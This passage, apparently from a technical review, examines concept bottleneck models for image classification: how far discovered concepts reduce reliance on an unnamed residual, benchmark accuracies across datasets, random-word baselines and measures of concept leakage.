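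*need before − need after = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,c') = I(Y;c'|C)*

*Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Gadgil, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves this equality for a model that chooses which feature to look at next. Conditional mutual information is never negative (*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, 2020), so need cannot rise. Intuitively, an ideal predictor can ignore a concept that doesn't help.

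The best possible accuracy cannot fall either, but it may stay the same while the cross-entropy improves. Suppose the concepts give "cat" a probability of 70% for some group of photographs, and a new concept splits the group into halves with probabilities of 85% and 55%. The best answer is still "cat" for every photograph, and it is still right 70% of the time. The remaining uncertainty falls from 0.88 to 0.80 bits, an improvement that would be missed by tracking only accuracy.

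Under this argument, a concept can still help more than the one before it. *Breaking Free from MMI* notes that the information a variable adds can be larger or smaller once another is known. In the earlier example where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, the first concept alone gives no information about the answer if all combinations are equally common. Adding the second then provides the full bit. A round with no gain can therefore come just before a large one, so any rule that stops after a few flat rounds may stop too early.

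### What the argument leaves out

Gadgil and colleagues show that an imperfect predictor incurs an extra loss equal to the mismatch. When a model learns from finite data, a new concept may increase this mismatch by more than it reduces H(Y|C), because the model has more weights to estimate. In an ordinary linear regression with 50 training examples, for instance, each useless extra input raises the expected squared error on new data by roughly 2%, while slightly reducing the training error. The measured need for a residual can therefore rise even though the ideal need does not.

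Concept models also restrict the predictor, usually to a linear layer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a version of information that counts only what a given class of predictors can use. For example, an intercepted message may contain all the information about an opponent's plans but be useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. With unlimited data, adding a concept still cannot worsen a linear layer's best fit, since the concept's weight can be zero, but the layer may be unable to use the information the concept supplies.

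The argument also compares the concepts with the whole input, but an actual residual may carry only part of it. For example, suppose a model must predict whether a cat is black or white from a photograph, and half the photographs of each colour are printed as negatives. The residual is one number that records whether the cat looks dark or light. With no concepts, this number is useless, because a dark shape is equally likely to be a black cat or a negative of a white one. Once the concept "negative print" is added, the concept and the residual together always determine the colour. The concept alone is still no better than guessing, so adding it raises the residual's contribution from zero to 50 percentage points of accuracy, although the need for information from the whole photograph has not changed.

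None of this alone determines how much the model relies on the residual, because that also depends on how the model is trained. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that switching off the side channel more often during training increased the concepts' importance.

### A worked example

A small example with exact numbers shows how need can fall with each discovery round. Suppose a severity score y for knee arthritis depends on three concepts: bone spurs (a), narrow joint space (b) and swelling (c). Each equals +1 if present and −1 if absent, all combinations are equally common, and

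*y = 3a + 2b + c + 0.5ab*

The last term is an interaction that raises the score by 0.5 when spurs and narrowing are both present or both absent, and lowers it by 0.5 when only one is present.

The target is now a number, so squared error replaces cross-entropy. Gadgil and colleagues prove the corresponding result: with an ideal predictor, a new feature reduces the expected squared error by exactly the variance it explains. The four terms of y are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 9 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 14.25. A linear predictor that gains one concept per round does as follows:

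| Concepts in the bank | Best linear prediction | Left unexplained | Variance left | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3a + 2b + c + 0.5ab | 14.25 | 100% |
| a | 3a | 2b + c + 0.5ab | 5.25 | 36.8% |
| a, b | 3a + 2b | c + 0.5ab | 1.25 | 8.8% |
| a, b, c | 3a + 2b + c | 0.5ab | 0.25 | 1.8% |

The unexplained share drops steeply at first partly because of the order in which the concepts are found. If discovery found swelling first, then narrowing, then spurs, the share would fall to 93.0%, 64.9% and 1.8%. A method that always picks the concept most correlated with the remainder, as in *AnyBottle*, produces the order in the table. A flattening curve is therefore partly a result of the selection rule, and doesn't show that concepts found later would have been unimportant on their own.

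Refitting after each round also prevents the method from choosing duplicates. Suppose the candidates include a noisy copy of a that agrees with it 90% of the time at random. The copy's average product with y is 2.4, compared with 3 for a and 2 for b, so an initial ranking would place it second. But once a is in the bank, the copy is uncorrelated with the residual, and the method chooses b next.

The table shows how much a residual is needed, but it doesn't measure how much a trained model relies on one. Even with all three concepts in the bank, a jointly trained model could base its answer entirely on a single residual number, like the one-neuron cat classifier described earlier.

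The final 1.8% remains because the product ab is uncorrelated with a, b and c, so no weighting of the three concepts can reproduce any of it. A predictor that can multiply concepts would leave 7.0% unexplained after a and b, and nothing after c. A linear predictor could also reach zero if the bank gained a concept for "spurs and narrowing together". If that concept is scored 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, it equals (1 + a + b + ab) ÷ 4, so the linear layer can recover ab by multiplying the concept by 4 and subtracting 1, a and b. Discovery can add such a concept only if the candidate bank has a word for the combination and the features contain a direction that tracks it.

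## How much of the accuracy gap do discovered concepts close, and when do gains stop?

A finished Res-CBM has no residual, so its accuracy shows how well the discovered concepts make up for the residual's removal. Shang and colleagues ran 10 discovery rounds on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100. They compared the results with the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, with and without its residual, and with LaBo, an earlier concept model that uses a language model's descriptions of each class as its concepts.

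| Model | Concepts, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Concepts, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, concepts only | 175 | 80.44% | 440 | 53.79% |
| Post-hoc hybrid, with residual | 175 | 87.57% | 440 | 66.83% |
| LaBo, largest bank tested | 300 | 87.52% | 2,000 | 67.36% |
| Res-CBM | 237 + 10 | 88.03% | 372 + 15 | 67.91% |
| Linear probe | none | 88.58% | none | 69.95% |

Res-CBM came within 0.6 points of the linear probe on CIFAR-10 and about 2 points on CIFAR-100. It also slightly beat the post-hoc hybrid. The hybrid's residual has access to every feature, so the hybrid could in principle match the probe, and its shortfall probably comes from how it was trained. Its lower score therefore doesn't mean that a few discovered words contain more information than a full residual. Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 69.9% for the same kind of hybrid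 on CIFAR-100, which would put it 2 points ahead of Res-CBM.

Because the models start from different banks, it is also unclear how much of Res-CBM's accuracy comes from discovery. Shang and colleagues give no CIFAR accuracy for their base banks alone. Res-CBM may have started with a better bank and been nearly as accurate before the first round of discovery. The length of the bank doesn't explain its lead over the post-hoc model, which reached only 82.08% on CIFAR-10 with 1,058 words.

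### Six datasets with a before and an after

For six other datasets, Shang and colleagues do report accuracy before and after discovery. Five are parts of LAD, a collection of photographs with attribute labels, and the sixth is the bird dataset CUB. Each model gained 30 discovered concepts. From the published accuracies, one can calculate how much of the distance to the linear probe these concepts covered:

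*share of gap closed = (accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ (probe accuracy − accuracy before)*

For the animals, this is (89.79 − 78.97) ÷ (94.32 − 78.97), or about 70%.

| Dataset | Words at the start | Before | After | Linear probe | Share of gap closed | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (LAD-A) | 229 | 78.97% | 89.79% | 94.32% | 70% | 4.5 |
| Electronics (LAD-E) | 204 | 77.09% | 80.45% | 86.61% | 35% | 6.2 |
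| Fruits (LAD-F) | 197 | 43.56% | 66.24% | 73.93% | 75% | 7.7 |
| Hairstyles (LAD-H) | 162 | 14.29% | 38.62% | 49.24% | 70% | 10.6 |
| Vehicles (LAD-V) | 242 | 75.48% | 83.01% | 86.71% | 67% | 3.7 |
| Birds (CUB) | 177 | 59.87% | 62.43% | 72.14% | 21% | 9.7 |

Together, the 30 concepts recovered about 63% of the accuracy points that the base banks had lost. This is good evidence that adding concepts can greatly reduce the need for a residual, at least with a linear predictor, but it is not evidence about how much a model relies on the residual when it has one.

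Almost any extra words might have produced some of the gain, because the base banks were poor. On all six datasets they did worse than a concept model trained on human attribute labels, and on hairstyles they reached 14% accuracy, compared with 34% for that model. The version of CLIP in these experiments describes an image with 1,024 numbers, and a bank of 200 words covers at most 200 of those dimensions. Each further word normally adds a dimension, which gives the linear classifier more information about the image even if the word is irrelevant to the task.

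The natural control would be to add 30 random words from the candidate bank instead of 30 discovered ones. Shang and colleagues don't report this control, but Gong and colleagues made a similar comparison for their method, which picks the concepts that best reconstruct the image features. The concepts it picked beat random ones at every bank size, and the advantage was clearest in small banks. The concepts Res-CBM discovers probably beat random words too, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

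### Why the birds gained so little

Sampling error could account for part of the low figure. The standard bird test set has 5,794 photographs, so a difference between two independent accuracies near 60% has a 95% margin of about 1.8 points. The measured gain was 2.6 points, so the share of the gap closed could be from about 6% to 35%. Both models were tested on the same photographs, which probably makes the true margin narrower. Even the top of that range only equals the next lowest result, for electronics, which Shang and colleagues do not explain.

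The Res-CBM paper suggests that the accuracy gap on birds comes from the vocabulary, because the common words in the candidate bank may not capture the subtle differences between similar species. It proposes building a specialised bank for such tasks, but lists this as an open problem. The tests with few training images fit this explanation. On birds and flowers, Res-CBM beat the linear probe when there were very few labelled images per class, but fell behind as the number grew. Extra images help the probe learn fine distinctions, but they can't help a concept model that has no words for them.

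Simple words also make it hard to express which colour belongs to which part. Suppose one bird has a yellow crown and a black breast, and another has a black crown and a yellow breast. Both should score high on "yellow", "black", "crown" and "breast", so no weighting of these four scores can tell the birds apart if each score reflects only its word's meaning. A phrase such as "yellow crown" would solve this, but the candidate bank leaves out such compounds.

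A better vocabulary is unlikely to close the gap by itself, though. Shang and colleagues also tested a post-hoc model that used the text of the dataset's expert attributes, which describe the colours and shapes of particular body parts. It reached 63.63% accuracy, which would have closed only 31% of the gap.

Gong and colleagues' concept model did far better with the same version of CLIP, reaching 72.01% accuracy on the birds against the probe's 72.14%. They changed both the words and the scoring. To get the words, they used a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in the image features and a language model to describe them. To score an image, they looked for a small set of concepts whose vectors add up to the image's feature vector, instead of measuring each word's similarity to the image. In a separate test on three datasets, this scoring method was considerably more accurate than similarity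 scores.

Concepts can therefore close at least part of the 9.7-point accuracy gap that Res-CBM left on the birds. This conclusion is tentative, because scores chosen to reconstruct the whole feature vector may suffer from leakage.

Gong and colleagues also reran Res-CBM with a larger version of CLIP. Res-CBM scored below the probe by 9.4 points on aircraft models, 7.5 on skin tumours and 5.3 on birds, but by only 0.9 on ImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The gap on flowers was only 1.6 points, even though those classes are also fine-grained.

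### Why a few vectors are enough for ten classes

Adding residual vectors until accuracy stops rising might show how many concepts are missing. Shang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with Label-free CBM, another concept model that gets its concepts from a language model. Accuracy rose with the number of unnamed residual vectors they attached, until it levelled off at around 15 vectors.

This is not a count of missing concepts. A linear residual with D vectors adds the following to the scores of K classes:

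*residual scores = B·U·f*

where U holds the D vectors and B holds their weights for each class. The product B·U is a single matrix with K rows, one per class, so its rank (the number of independent directions it uses) is at most K. K vectors, one for each class, can therefore do whatever the residual does.

K − 1 vectors are enough. Only the differences between class scores matter, so subtracting the average row from every row leaves the predictions unchanged. The rows then add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, nine vectors can therefore reproduce the effect of any linear residual on the predictions.

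To see why the number of missing concepts doesn't matter, suppose a model must tell cats from dogs and its bank lacks four useful concepts: whiskers, slit pupils, a long snout and floppy ears. Each has a direction in the features, u₁ to u₄, and together they should change the cat score relative to the dog score by

*1.2·(u₁·f) + 0.8·(u₂·f) − 0.9·(u₃·f) − 0.5·(u₄·f)*

This equals v·f for the single vector v = 1.2u₁ + 0.8u₂ − 0.9u₃ − 0.5u₄, so one residual vector can replace all four concepts. If a hundred more were missing, v would point in a different direction, but one vector would still be enough. With ten classes, we could infer the number of missing concepts from the plateau only if there were fewer than nine.

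The gains beyond nine vectors in the experiment must have come from something other than extra expressive power. More vectors may make training easier. They can also reduce the penalty on large weights. For example, if the penalty is the sum of squared weights, splitting a weight of 1 evenly between two copies of the same vector halves the penalty.

Res-CBM discovered ten concepts on CIFAR-10 because Shang and colleagues gave it ten residual vectors, and it would have discovered ten regardless of how many concepts the bank was missing. Each round also replaces one vector with one word, although the vector may be a mixture that would take many words to describe.

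The residual may have been too small for the birds, which could be another reason for the low share there. A linear classifier for 200 species can use up to 199 directions, and Shang and colleagues gave the model 30. The LAD datasets have at most 50 classes each, so 30 vectors cover a much larger fraction of the directions their classifiers can use. The accuracy of the bird model with its 30 unnamed vectors would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the words and how much to the number of vectors, but Shang and colleagues don't report it.

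They do suggest a range for a reasonable number of concepts, from log₂ n for n classes up to d, the number of dimensions in the features. The lower end comes from treating concepts as yes-or-no questions. Four questions have 16 possible sets of answers, enough to give each of ten classes its own. This works only if the model's answers are always correct and are the same for every image of a class. At the upper end, d independent concept vectors determine the feature vector completely, so further concepts give a linear classifier no new information. For CIFAR-10 the range runs from 4 to 1,024, which is too wide to show when discovery should stop.

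### Accuracy as the bank grows

Tan and colleagues come closest to publishing a curve of the residual against the number of concepts. They trained a bird classifier that reached 83.3% accuracy, then tried to rebuild its weights from random samples of LaBo's 10,000 bird descriptions, 50 for each of 200 species. The error in the table is the total squared length of the part of the weights that the sampled descriptions could not reproduce.

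| Share of descriptions | Approximate number | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 287.7 | 44.1% |
| 6% | 600 | 232.7 | 61.1% |
| 8% | 800 | 138.1 | 64.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 68.1 | 80.3% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 32.4 | 82.9% |

The unexplained part shrinks at every step, while accuracy rises unevenly and nearly stops improving at around 1,000 descriptions. Going from 600 to 800 descriptions reduced the error by 41% and raised accuracy by about 3 points. Going from 800 to 1,000 reduced the error by 51% and raised accuracy by 16 points.

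The plateau probably depends more on the number of dimensions in the features than on what the descriptions say about birds. These features also have 1,024 dimensions, and any 1,024 linearly independent vectors can reproduce a set of weights exactly, whatever the vectors represent. A random sample of 1,000 descriptions comes close to that number. With 2,000, the error would be zero if the descriptions covered every dimension and the fit was exact. The error was not zero, perhaps because many of the descriptions are near-duplicates.

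Gong and colleagues found a much earlier plateau. Their accuracy, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the birds, was reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped rising at 300. They conclude that the required number doesn't depend on the number of classes. That makes sense for their method, which selects concepts to reconstruct the image features and doesn't use the class labels. (The average makes the claim hard to check, since it combines datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes.)

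Stammer and colleagues select concepts for the task instead, and the number of concepts needed varies widely. The last column of the table shows how many concepts their procedure ended with when it picked them at random.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy relative to teacher | Concepts with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points | 185 |
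| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 |

The skin-lesion results show that the number of classes doesn't determine the number of concepts. A linear classifier for seven classes needs only six directions, but Stammer and colleagues selected 447 concepts and still fell 2.2 points short. They attribute the shortfall to a difficult task and a weak, noisy teacher. They first trained the sparse autoencoder on general images, so the source of the concepts may also matter.

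The point where gains stop also depends on the method. On Imagenette, random selection took 185 concepts to do about as well as careful selection did with 34. With concepts that could only be present or absent, careful selection needed 90. These numbers therefore don't measure how many concepts the task "really" contains.

Most of the accuracy usually comes from early concepts. On Imagenette, the dog breeds and the mixed set, the final model needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy. Later concepts can still improve accuracy on particular classes. On Imagenette, the 11th round added a pattern for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the 15th added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

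Accuracy rises differently on other tasks. The skin-lesion model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. A model that sorts news articles by topic needed 63 concepts to reach 90% and only one more to reach 95%, so accuracy can stay modest while many concepts are added and then rise suddenly.

Late gains can also be illusory. Stammer and colleagues decide when to stop adding concepts by checking accuracy on a validation set, separate from the test images. On the skin lesions, a stricter stopping rule added an average of 43 concepts and brought the model 5.7 points closer to its teacher on the validation set, but only 0.4 points closer on the test images. When the validation set is small, accuracy on it can keep rising because the selection is fitting noise.

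### Learning the vectors first and naming them later

HybridCBM, a model by Liu and colleagues, learns all its new concepts at once. It has a static bank of descriptions from the language model GPT-3.5 and a dynamic bank of learned vectors, and the two banks are the same size by default. A single linear layer takes the scores from both banks. During training, penalties push each learned vector towards the images and name of one class, keep it different from the other vectors, and make the dynamic bank resemble the static one. After training, a separate network translates each vector into a phrase, such as "yellowish throat".

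Liu and colleagues criticise Res-CBM for being unable to learn anything outside its candidate bank, and they consider it an open question whether its residual structure is effective. The first criticism fits the weak results on birds. But HybridCBM doesn't fully solve the problem, because its dynamic bank still works like a residual with a description attached to each part. The phrases label the vectors without changing them, so the accuracy would be the same if every phrase were wrong.

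HybridCBM's advantage over Res-CBM is also small. Both models reached 88.03% on CIFAR-10, and HybridCBM was about half a point better on CIFAR-100, at 68.38%. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the learned vectors with captions of training images. Accuracy fell to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and 60.7% on CIFAR-100, so those captions could not fully replace the learned vectors. However, the captions were not optimised for the task. A more direct test would convert the phrases for the learned vectors back into CLIP vectors, refit the classifier and measure how much accuracy remains.

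The most useful experiment varied the share of learned vectors while keeping the total number of concepts fixed. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets with ten concepts per class. The linear probe averaged 87.09%.

| Share of learned vectors | With selected descriptions | With random descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.27% | 82.88% |
| 20% | 85.47% | 85.28% |
| 40% | 86.28% | 86.30% |
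| 60% | 86.51% | 86.62% |
| 80% | 86.87% | 86.82% |
| 100% | 87.13% | 87.13% |

Replacing the first fifth of the descriptions with learned vectors closed 43% of the gap to the probe when the descriptions were carefully selected, and 57% when they were random. Later replacements added less. Concept discovery would do the reverse, replacing learned vectors with words. Going from 100% learned vectors to 80% lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points, while going from 20% to none lowered it by 1.2 or 2.4 points. This suggests that words can replace much of a residual with little loss of accuracy, and that most of the loss comes from replacing the last part. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose these descriptions in advance, not to match particular learned vectors.

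With ten concepts per class, a 20% share means two learned vectors per class. By the same rank limit, that is already more than a linear classifier needs to match the probe, so the gains beyond 20% don't show that two vectors per class were too few to hold the missing information. Incomplete training or the penalty that keeps the final layer sparse seems more likely to explain those gains. The penalties on the learned vectors are not the main reason, since removing them raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points in a related test.

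A model with a residual can also be almost as accurate with a bad concept bank as with a good one. Without learned vectors, carefully selected descriptions gave 1.4 points higher accuracy than random ones. With a 20% share of learned vectors, the difference was 0.2 points.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of descriptions in models without learned vectors. With 5, 10, 15 and 20 selected descriptions per class, average accuracy was 83.21%, 84.27%, 84.75% and 84.93%. The gains shrank from 1.1 to 0.5 to 0.2 points, and accuracy was leveling off about 2 points below the probe. More descriptions of the same kind would probably not have closed the rest of the gap, but the results of Gong and colleagues suggest that different concepts, or a different way of scoring them, might have.

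In the supplement to *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, a model with equal numbers of descriptions and learned vectors beat the probe by 2 points on aircraft, which had only 3,334 training photographs for 100 classes. The supplement also shows that learning too much of the bank can make the learned phrases less relevant. On the birds, GPT-4o judged 46% of the learned phrases it checked relevant to the image when half the bank was learned, but only 39% when all of it was.

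### The missing curve

None of these results shows how reliance changes from one discovery round to the next. The supplement from Shang and colleagues lists the size of each base bank and residual but gives no results for the rounds in between. For the birds, the published results cover only the start and end of 30 rounds, so the same total gain could have come mostly from the first five concepts or evenly from all 30.

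Most of the newer methods have no separate residual to measure. Stammer and colleagues track accuracy in every round, but their model uses only concepts. Gong and colleagues discard any part of the image features that their concepts can't reconstruct. In HybridCBM, the words and the learned vectors share one jointly trained classifier, so removing the vectors would not be a fair test of the words.

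*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) describes a text classification method that adds important concepts one step at a time while keeping a residual branch beside the concept bank. According to Stammer and colleagues, the method adds concepts until the residual branch levels off. Measuring how often that branch changes the answer after each step would directly give the missing curve of reliance on the residual against the number of concepts.

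Res-CBM could report a Sidechannel Independence Score for every round with almost no extra computation. Its two training passes already compute predictions with and without the residual, and comparing these predictions on the same test images would give the score.

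## Does a smaller residual show that the named concepts are the right ones?

A model can be impossible to understand even if it no longer relies on its residual. If the concept bank is large enough, a linear classifier can match the linear probe regardless of which words the bank contains. In smaller banks, information that the concept names don't describe can remain in the difference between a learned vector and its label, or in the exact values of the concept scores.

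### Why any d independent words are enough

The scores of d linearly independent concepts exactly determine an image's d-dimensional feature vector f, because they give d equations in d unknowns. Shang and colleagues point out that the final classifier can then undo the concept layer. If W is the matrix that maps f to the concept scores and B holds the linear probe's weights, a classifier with weights A = B·W⁻¹ gives the same output as the probe, because A·W·f = B·f.

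Take d = 2, and a probe that answers "cat" when 3f₁ − f₂ is positive. The bank contains two words that have nothing to do with cats, "mortgage" and "Tuesday", with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1):

*mortgage = f₁ + f₂*

*Tuesday = f₁ − f₂*

*3f₁ − f₂ = 1 × mortgage + 2 × Tuesday*

The concept model now gives the same answer as the probe on every image, and a linear residual couldn't improve it. But knowing that the concept "Tuesday" has double weight doesn't help anyone understand cats.

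Either word alone matches the probe's score only partially. If f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the score has variance 10. "Mortgage" alone reproduces 2 of the 10, and "Tuesday" alone reproduces 8. A direction chosen at random would reproduce 5 on average, which is half the variance, because it covers one of the two dimensions.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. With k random concepts, the expected squared error in reproducing a probe's score is limited by:

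*error ≤ λ·(1 − k/d)·‖w‖² for k < d, and error = 0 for k ≥ d*

Here w is the probe's weight vector and λ is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. Each random concept lowers the limit by 1/d of its starting value, so a discovery method that added nonsense in every round could steadily shrink the residual. Image features often vary mainly along a few directions, so the true error may be far below the limit, and a nonsense bank may work well long before it reaches d words.

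### Experiments with random words

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the bird dataset with a 512-dimensional version of CLIP. It used phrases of one to five random English words as concepts. With 512 concepts, the random phrases gave about the same accuracy as attributes written by GPT-3. With 256 they were still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply.

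Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combine random colours with the word "wings". These did worse than random phrases in large banks and better in small ones. Similar phrases have similar vectors, so a long list of them covers few new directions. They suspect that random phrases do well because their vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Strictly, the vectors only have to be linearly independent, but if they are nearly parallel, the classifier needs large opposing weights, which amplify noise.

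More recent experiments give similar results. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained linear concept models on 100 ImageNet classes, using as concepts either terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law or random strings such as "hboxpfschan". Accuracy stayed above 85%, and switching between relevant and irrelevant concepts made almost no difference. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that real concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random directions.

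Tapli and colleagues propose making the step from features to concept scores nonlinear, so that the final layer can't simply undo it. With this change, using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy is therefore more sensitive to the choice of words, but meaningless words could still in principle give high accuracy. The network learns to predict the similarity scores of a second vision-language model, and enough of those scores would determine that model's image features.

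They also propose a check to run before training. For each image, the check turns the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, the entropy averaged 3.66 with relevant concepts and 4.50 with concepts from Roman law. On the birds, it averaged 4.31 with the human-written attributes and 4.49 with Roman law, so the check barely separates the two on the dataset most often used to compare concept models.

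### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Random concepts work best in large numbers, so Srivastava and colleagues suggest comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC):

*NEC = number of nonzero weights in the final layer ÷ number of classes*

The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random layer consists of untrained random directions. VLG-CBM, the paper's own model, uses an object detector to check whether each concept appears in the training images.

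| Dataset and features | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP features, the random layer does poorly under the limit. In the last row, however, it beats Label-free CBM by 15 points and comes within 7 of VLG-CBM, probably because this ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise the 200 species, so even a random direction in its features helps to separate them. Without the random baseline, a model scoring 69% could look like a success.

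Showing a user a model's five largest weights is no substitute for training it with the limit. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the top five weights per class, 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's and 98% of those from the model of Yan and colleagues. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with the limit. The many small weights in the other models behave much like a residual, because they affect predictions and no user will read them all, even though each belongs to a named concept.

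A low NEC doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful either. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced VLG-CBM's concept names with nonsense such as "bird pizza" and found that, in some cases, the model still predicted correctly from just one or two of them. This happens because VLG-CBM uses its detector to check for a concept only in training images of the classes to which that concept belongs. If "bird pizza" belongs to one species, only images of that species can receive the label, so the concept becomes a label for that species.

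Even in a small bank, accuracy may depend more on how the concepts are selected than on how relevant the vocabulary is. Yan and colleagues used the class labels to select 32 attributes for the birds. Accuracy was 60.3% when they searched descriptions of the bird species and 60.4% when they searched descriptions of ImageNet's classes. The ImageNet list was partly relevant, since ImageNet includes dozens of birds. Picking 32 of the bird descriptions at random gave 40.6%.

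### The distance between a vector and its name

Res-CBM's banks have far fewer concepts than the features have dimensions, so the invertibility argument doesn't explain its accuracy. However, the names of its discovered concepts may not match the vectors in the bank. A discovery round trains a vector v and pulls it towards the vectors of real words. The published equations add v itself to the bank, and the paper describes no step that replaces v with the vector of the word it ends up near.

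If v and the word's vector w both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of s, v splits into a named and an unnamed part:

*v = s·w + √(1 − s²)·n*

The vector n is perpendicular to w and has no name. If v and w have a similarity of 0.8, the concept score is 0.8 times the word's score plus 0.6 times the score for n, so 36% of v's squared length is unnamed. At a similarity of 0.9, 19% is unnamed. If the other words in the bank can reproduce w, the classifier can subtract the named part and use n alone. Ten such vectors could give the classifier ten unnamed directions, and nine are enough to match the linear probe on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

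The size of s depends on the weight α of the pull and the number M of nearby words that exert it. Shang and colleagues chose α = 0.1 and M = 5 after varying each separately with ten residual vectors and measuring final accuracy and the average similarity between each discovered vector and its closest word. Large values of M lowered both measures. They explain that a small α is enough because the classification loss is already low when discovery starts, so a stronger pull would dominate that loss.

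Too strong a pull therefore lowers accuracy. A very weak one also lowered it, which is more surprising because a vector that isn't constrained to match the words should fit the training data at least as well as one that is. Perhaps the pull helps training or prevents overfitting. Or perhaps Shang and colleagues did replace the learned vectors with the word vectors before measuring accuracy, in which case the finished model would have no unnamed part n. Reporting accuracy with the learned vectors and again with the exact word vectors would settle this. They should also report how similar unrelated words are in the same space, since a similarity of 0.8 means little if "nectar" and "mortgage" reach 0.7.

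An exact word vector can still respond to the wrong thing in an image. Stammer and colleagues warn that naming a pattern by its closest CLIP text tends to miss the pattern's boundaries and counterexamples. They recommend a human check after automated tests that generate or edit images, for example to see whether a concept follows colour or shape. This process is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

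### When the residual moves into the concept scores

Suppose a model has to tell sparrows, gulls, cats and dogs apart, all equally common, using only the concept "wings". It gives every sparrow a score of 0.9, every gull 0.7, every cat 0.3 and every dog 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model detects wings perfectly. But because each kind of animal has its own score, a linear layer with one weight and one constant per class can also identify all four animals from it. The model needs no separate residual because the exact "wings" score already contains the extra information a residual would provide.

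Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this kind of leakage by comparing the predicted score ĉ with the true label c. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for one concept is:

*CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] ÷ H(y))*

In the example, the answer y has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether the animal has wings supplies 1 bit and the score supplies 2, so CTL is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts. A related measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares pairs of concepts in the same way to test whether one predicted score reveals more about another than the true labels would.

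Parisini and colleagues tested whether these measures predict how well a model performs when someone replaces every predicted concept with its true value. Two of their models had perfect concept and task accuracy on a dataset of coloured 3D shapes. After the replacement, one did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 points short. The second model had clearly higher leakage scores. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

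The conditions that call for concept discovery also encourage leakage. Models trained with concepts missing leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Those with a linear final layer leaked more in 7 of 9 when the task was not a linear function of the concepts. In Res-CBM, the base words have fixed vectors, so training can't push extra information into their scores. It can push information into the discovered vectors, which train on the classification loss. Parisini and colleagues warn that fixed CLIP scores may leak as well, because the geometry of the embeddings can carry information about the task that the concepts' true values would not. (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts side channels themselves as leakage, and defends some of it.)

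CTL requires true labels, which a newly discovered concept usually lacks. It also measures one concept at a time, so it could be low for hundreds of random words that each carry little information about the class but together determine it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had already found that leakage grows with the number of random concepts. In one of its experiments, a model predicted whether a number was odd or even from concepts that carry no information about this, and was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%.

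*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure that can detect information spread over several concepts. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, from weakest to strongest. As concepts are added in that order, it compares how accurately the answer can be predicted from the predicted concepts and from the true ones. It then averages the difference in the cases where the predicted concepts do better.

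A low leakage score can also come from a model that ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed CTL for four kinds of model trained on discovered concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two more flexible designs scored about 0.1. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of its concepts.

### Do the scores respond to the right part of the image?

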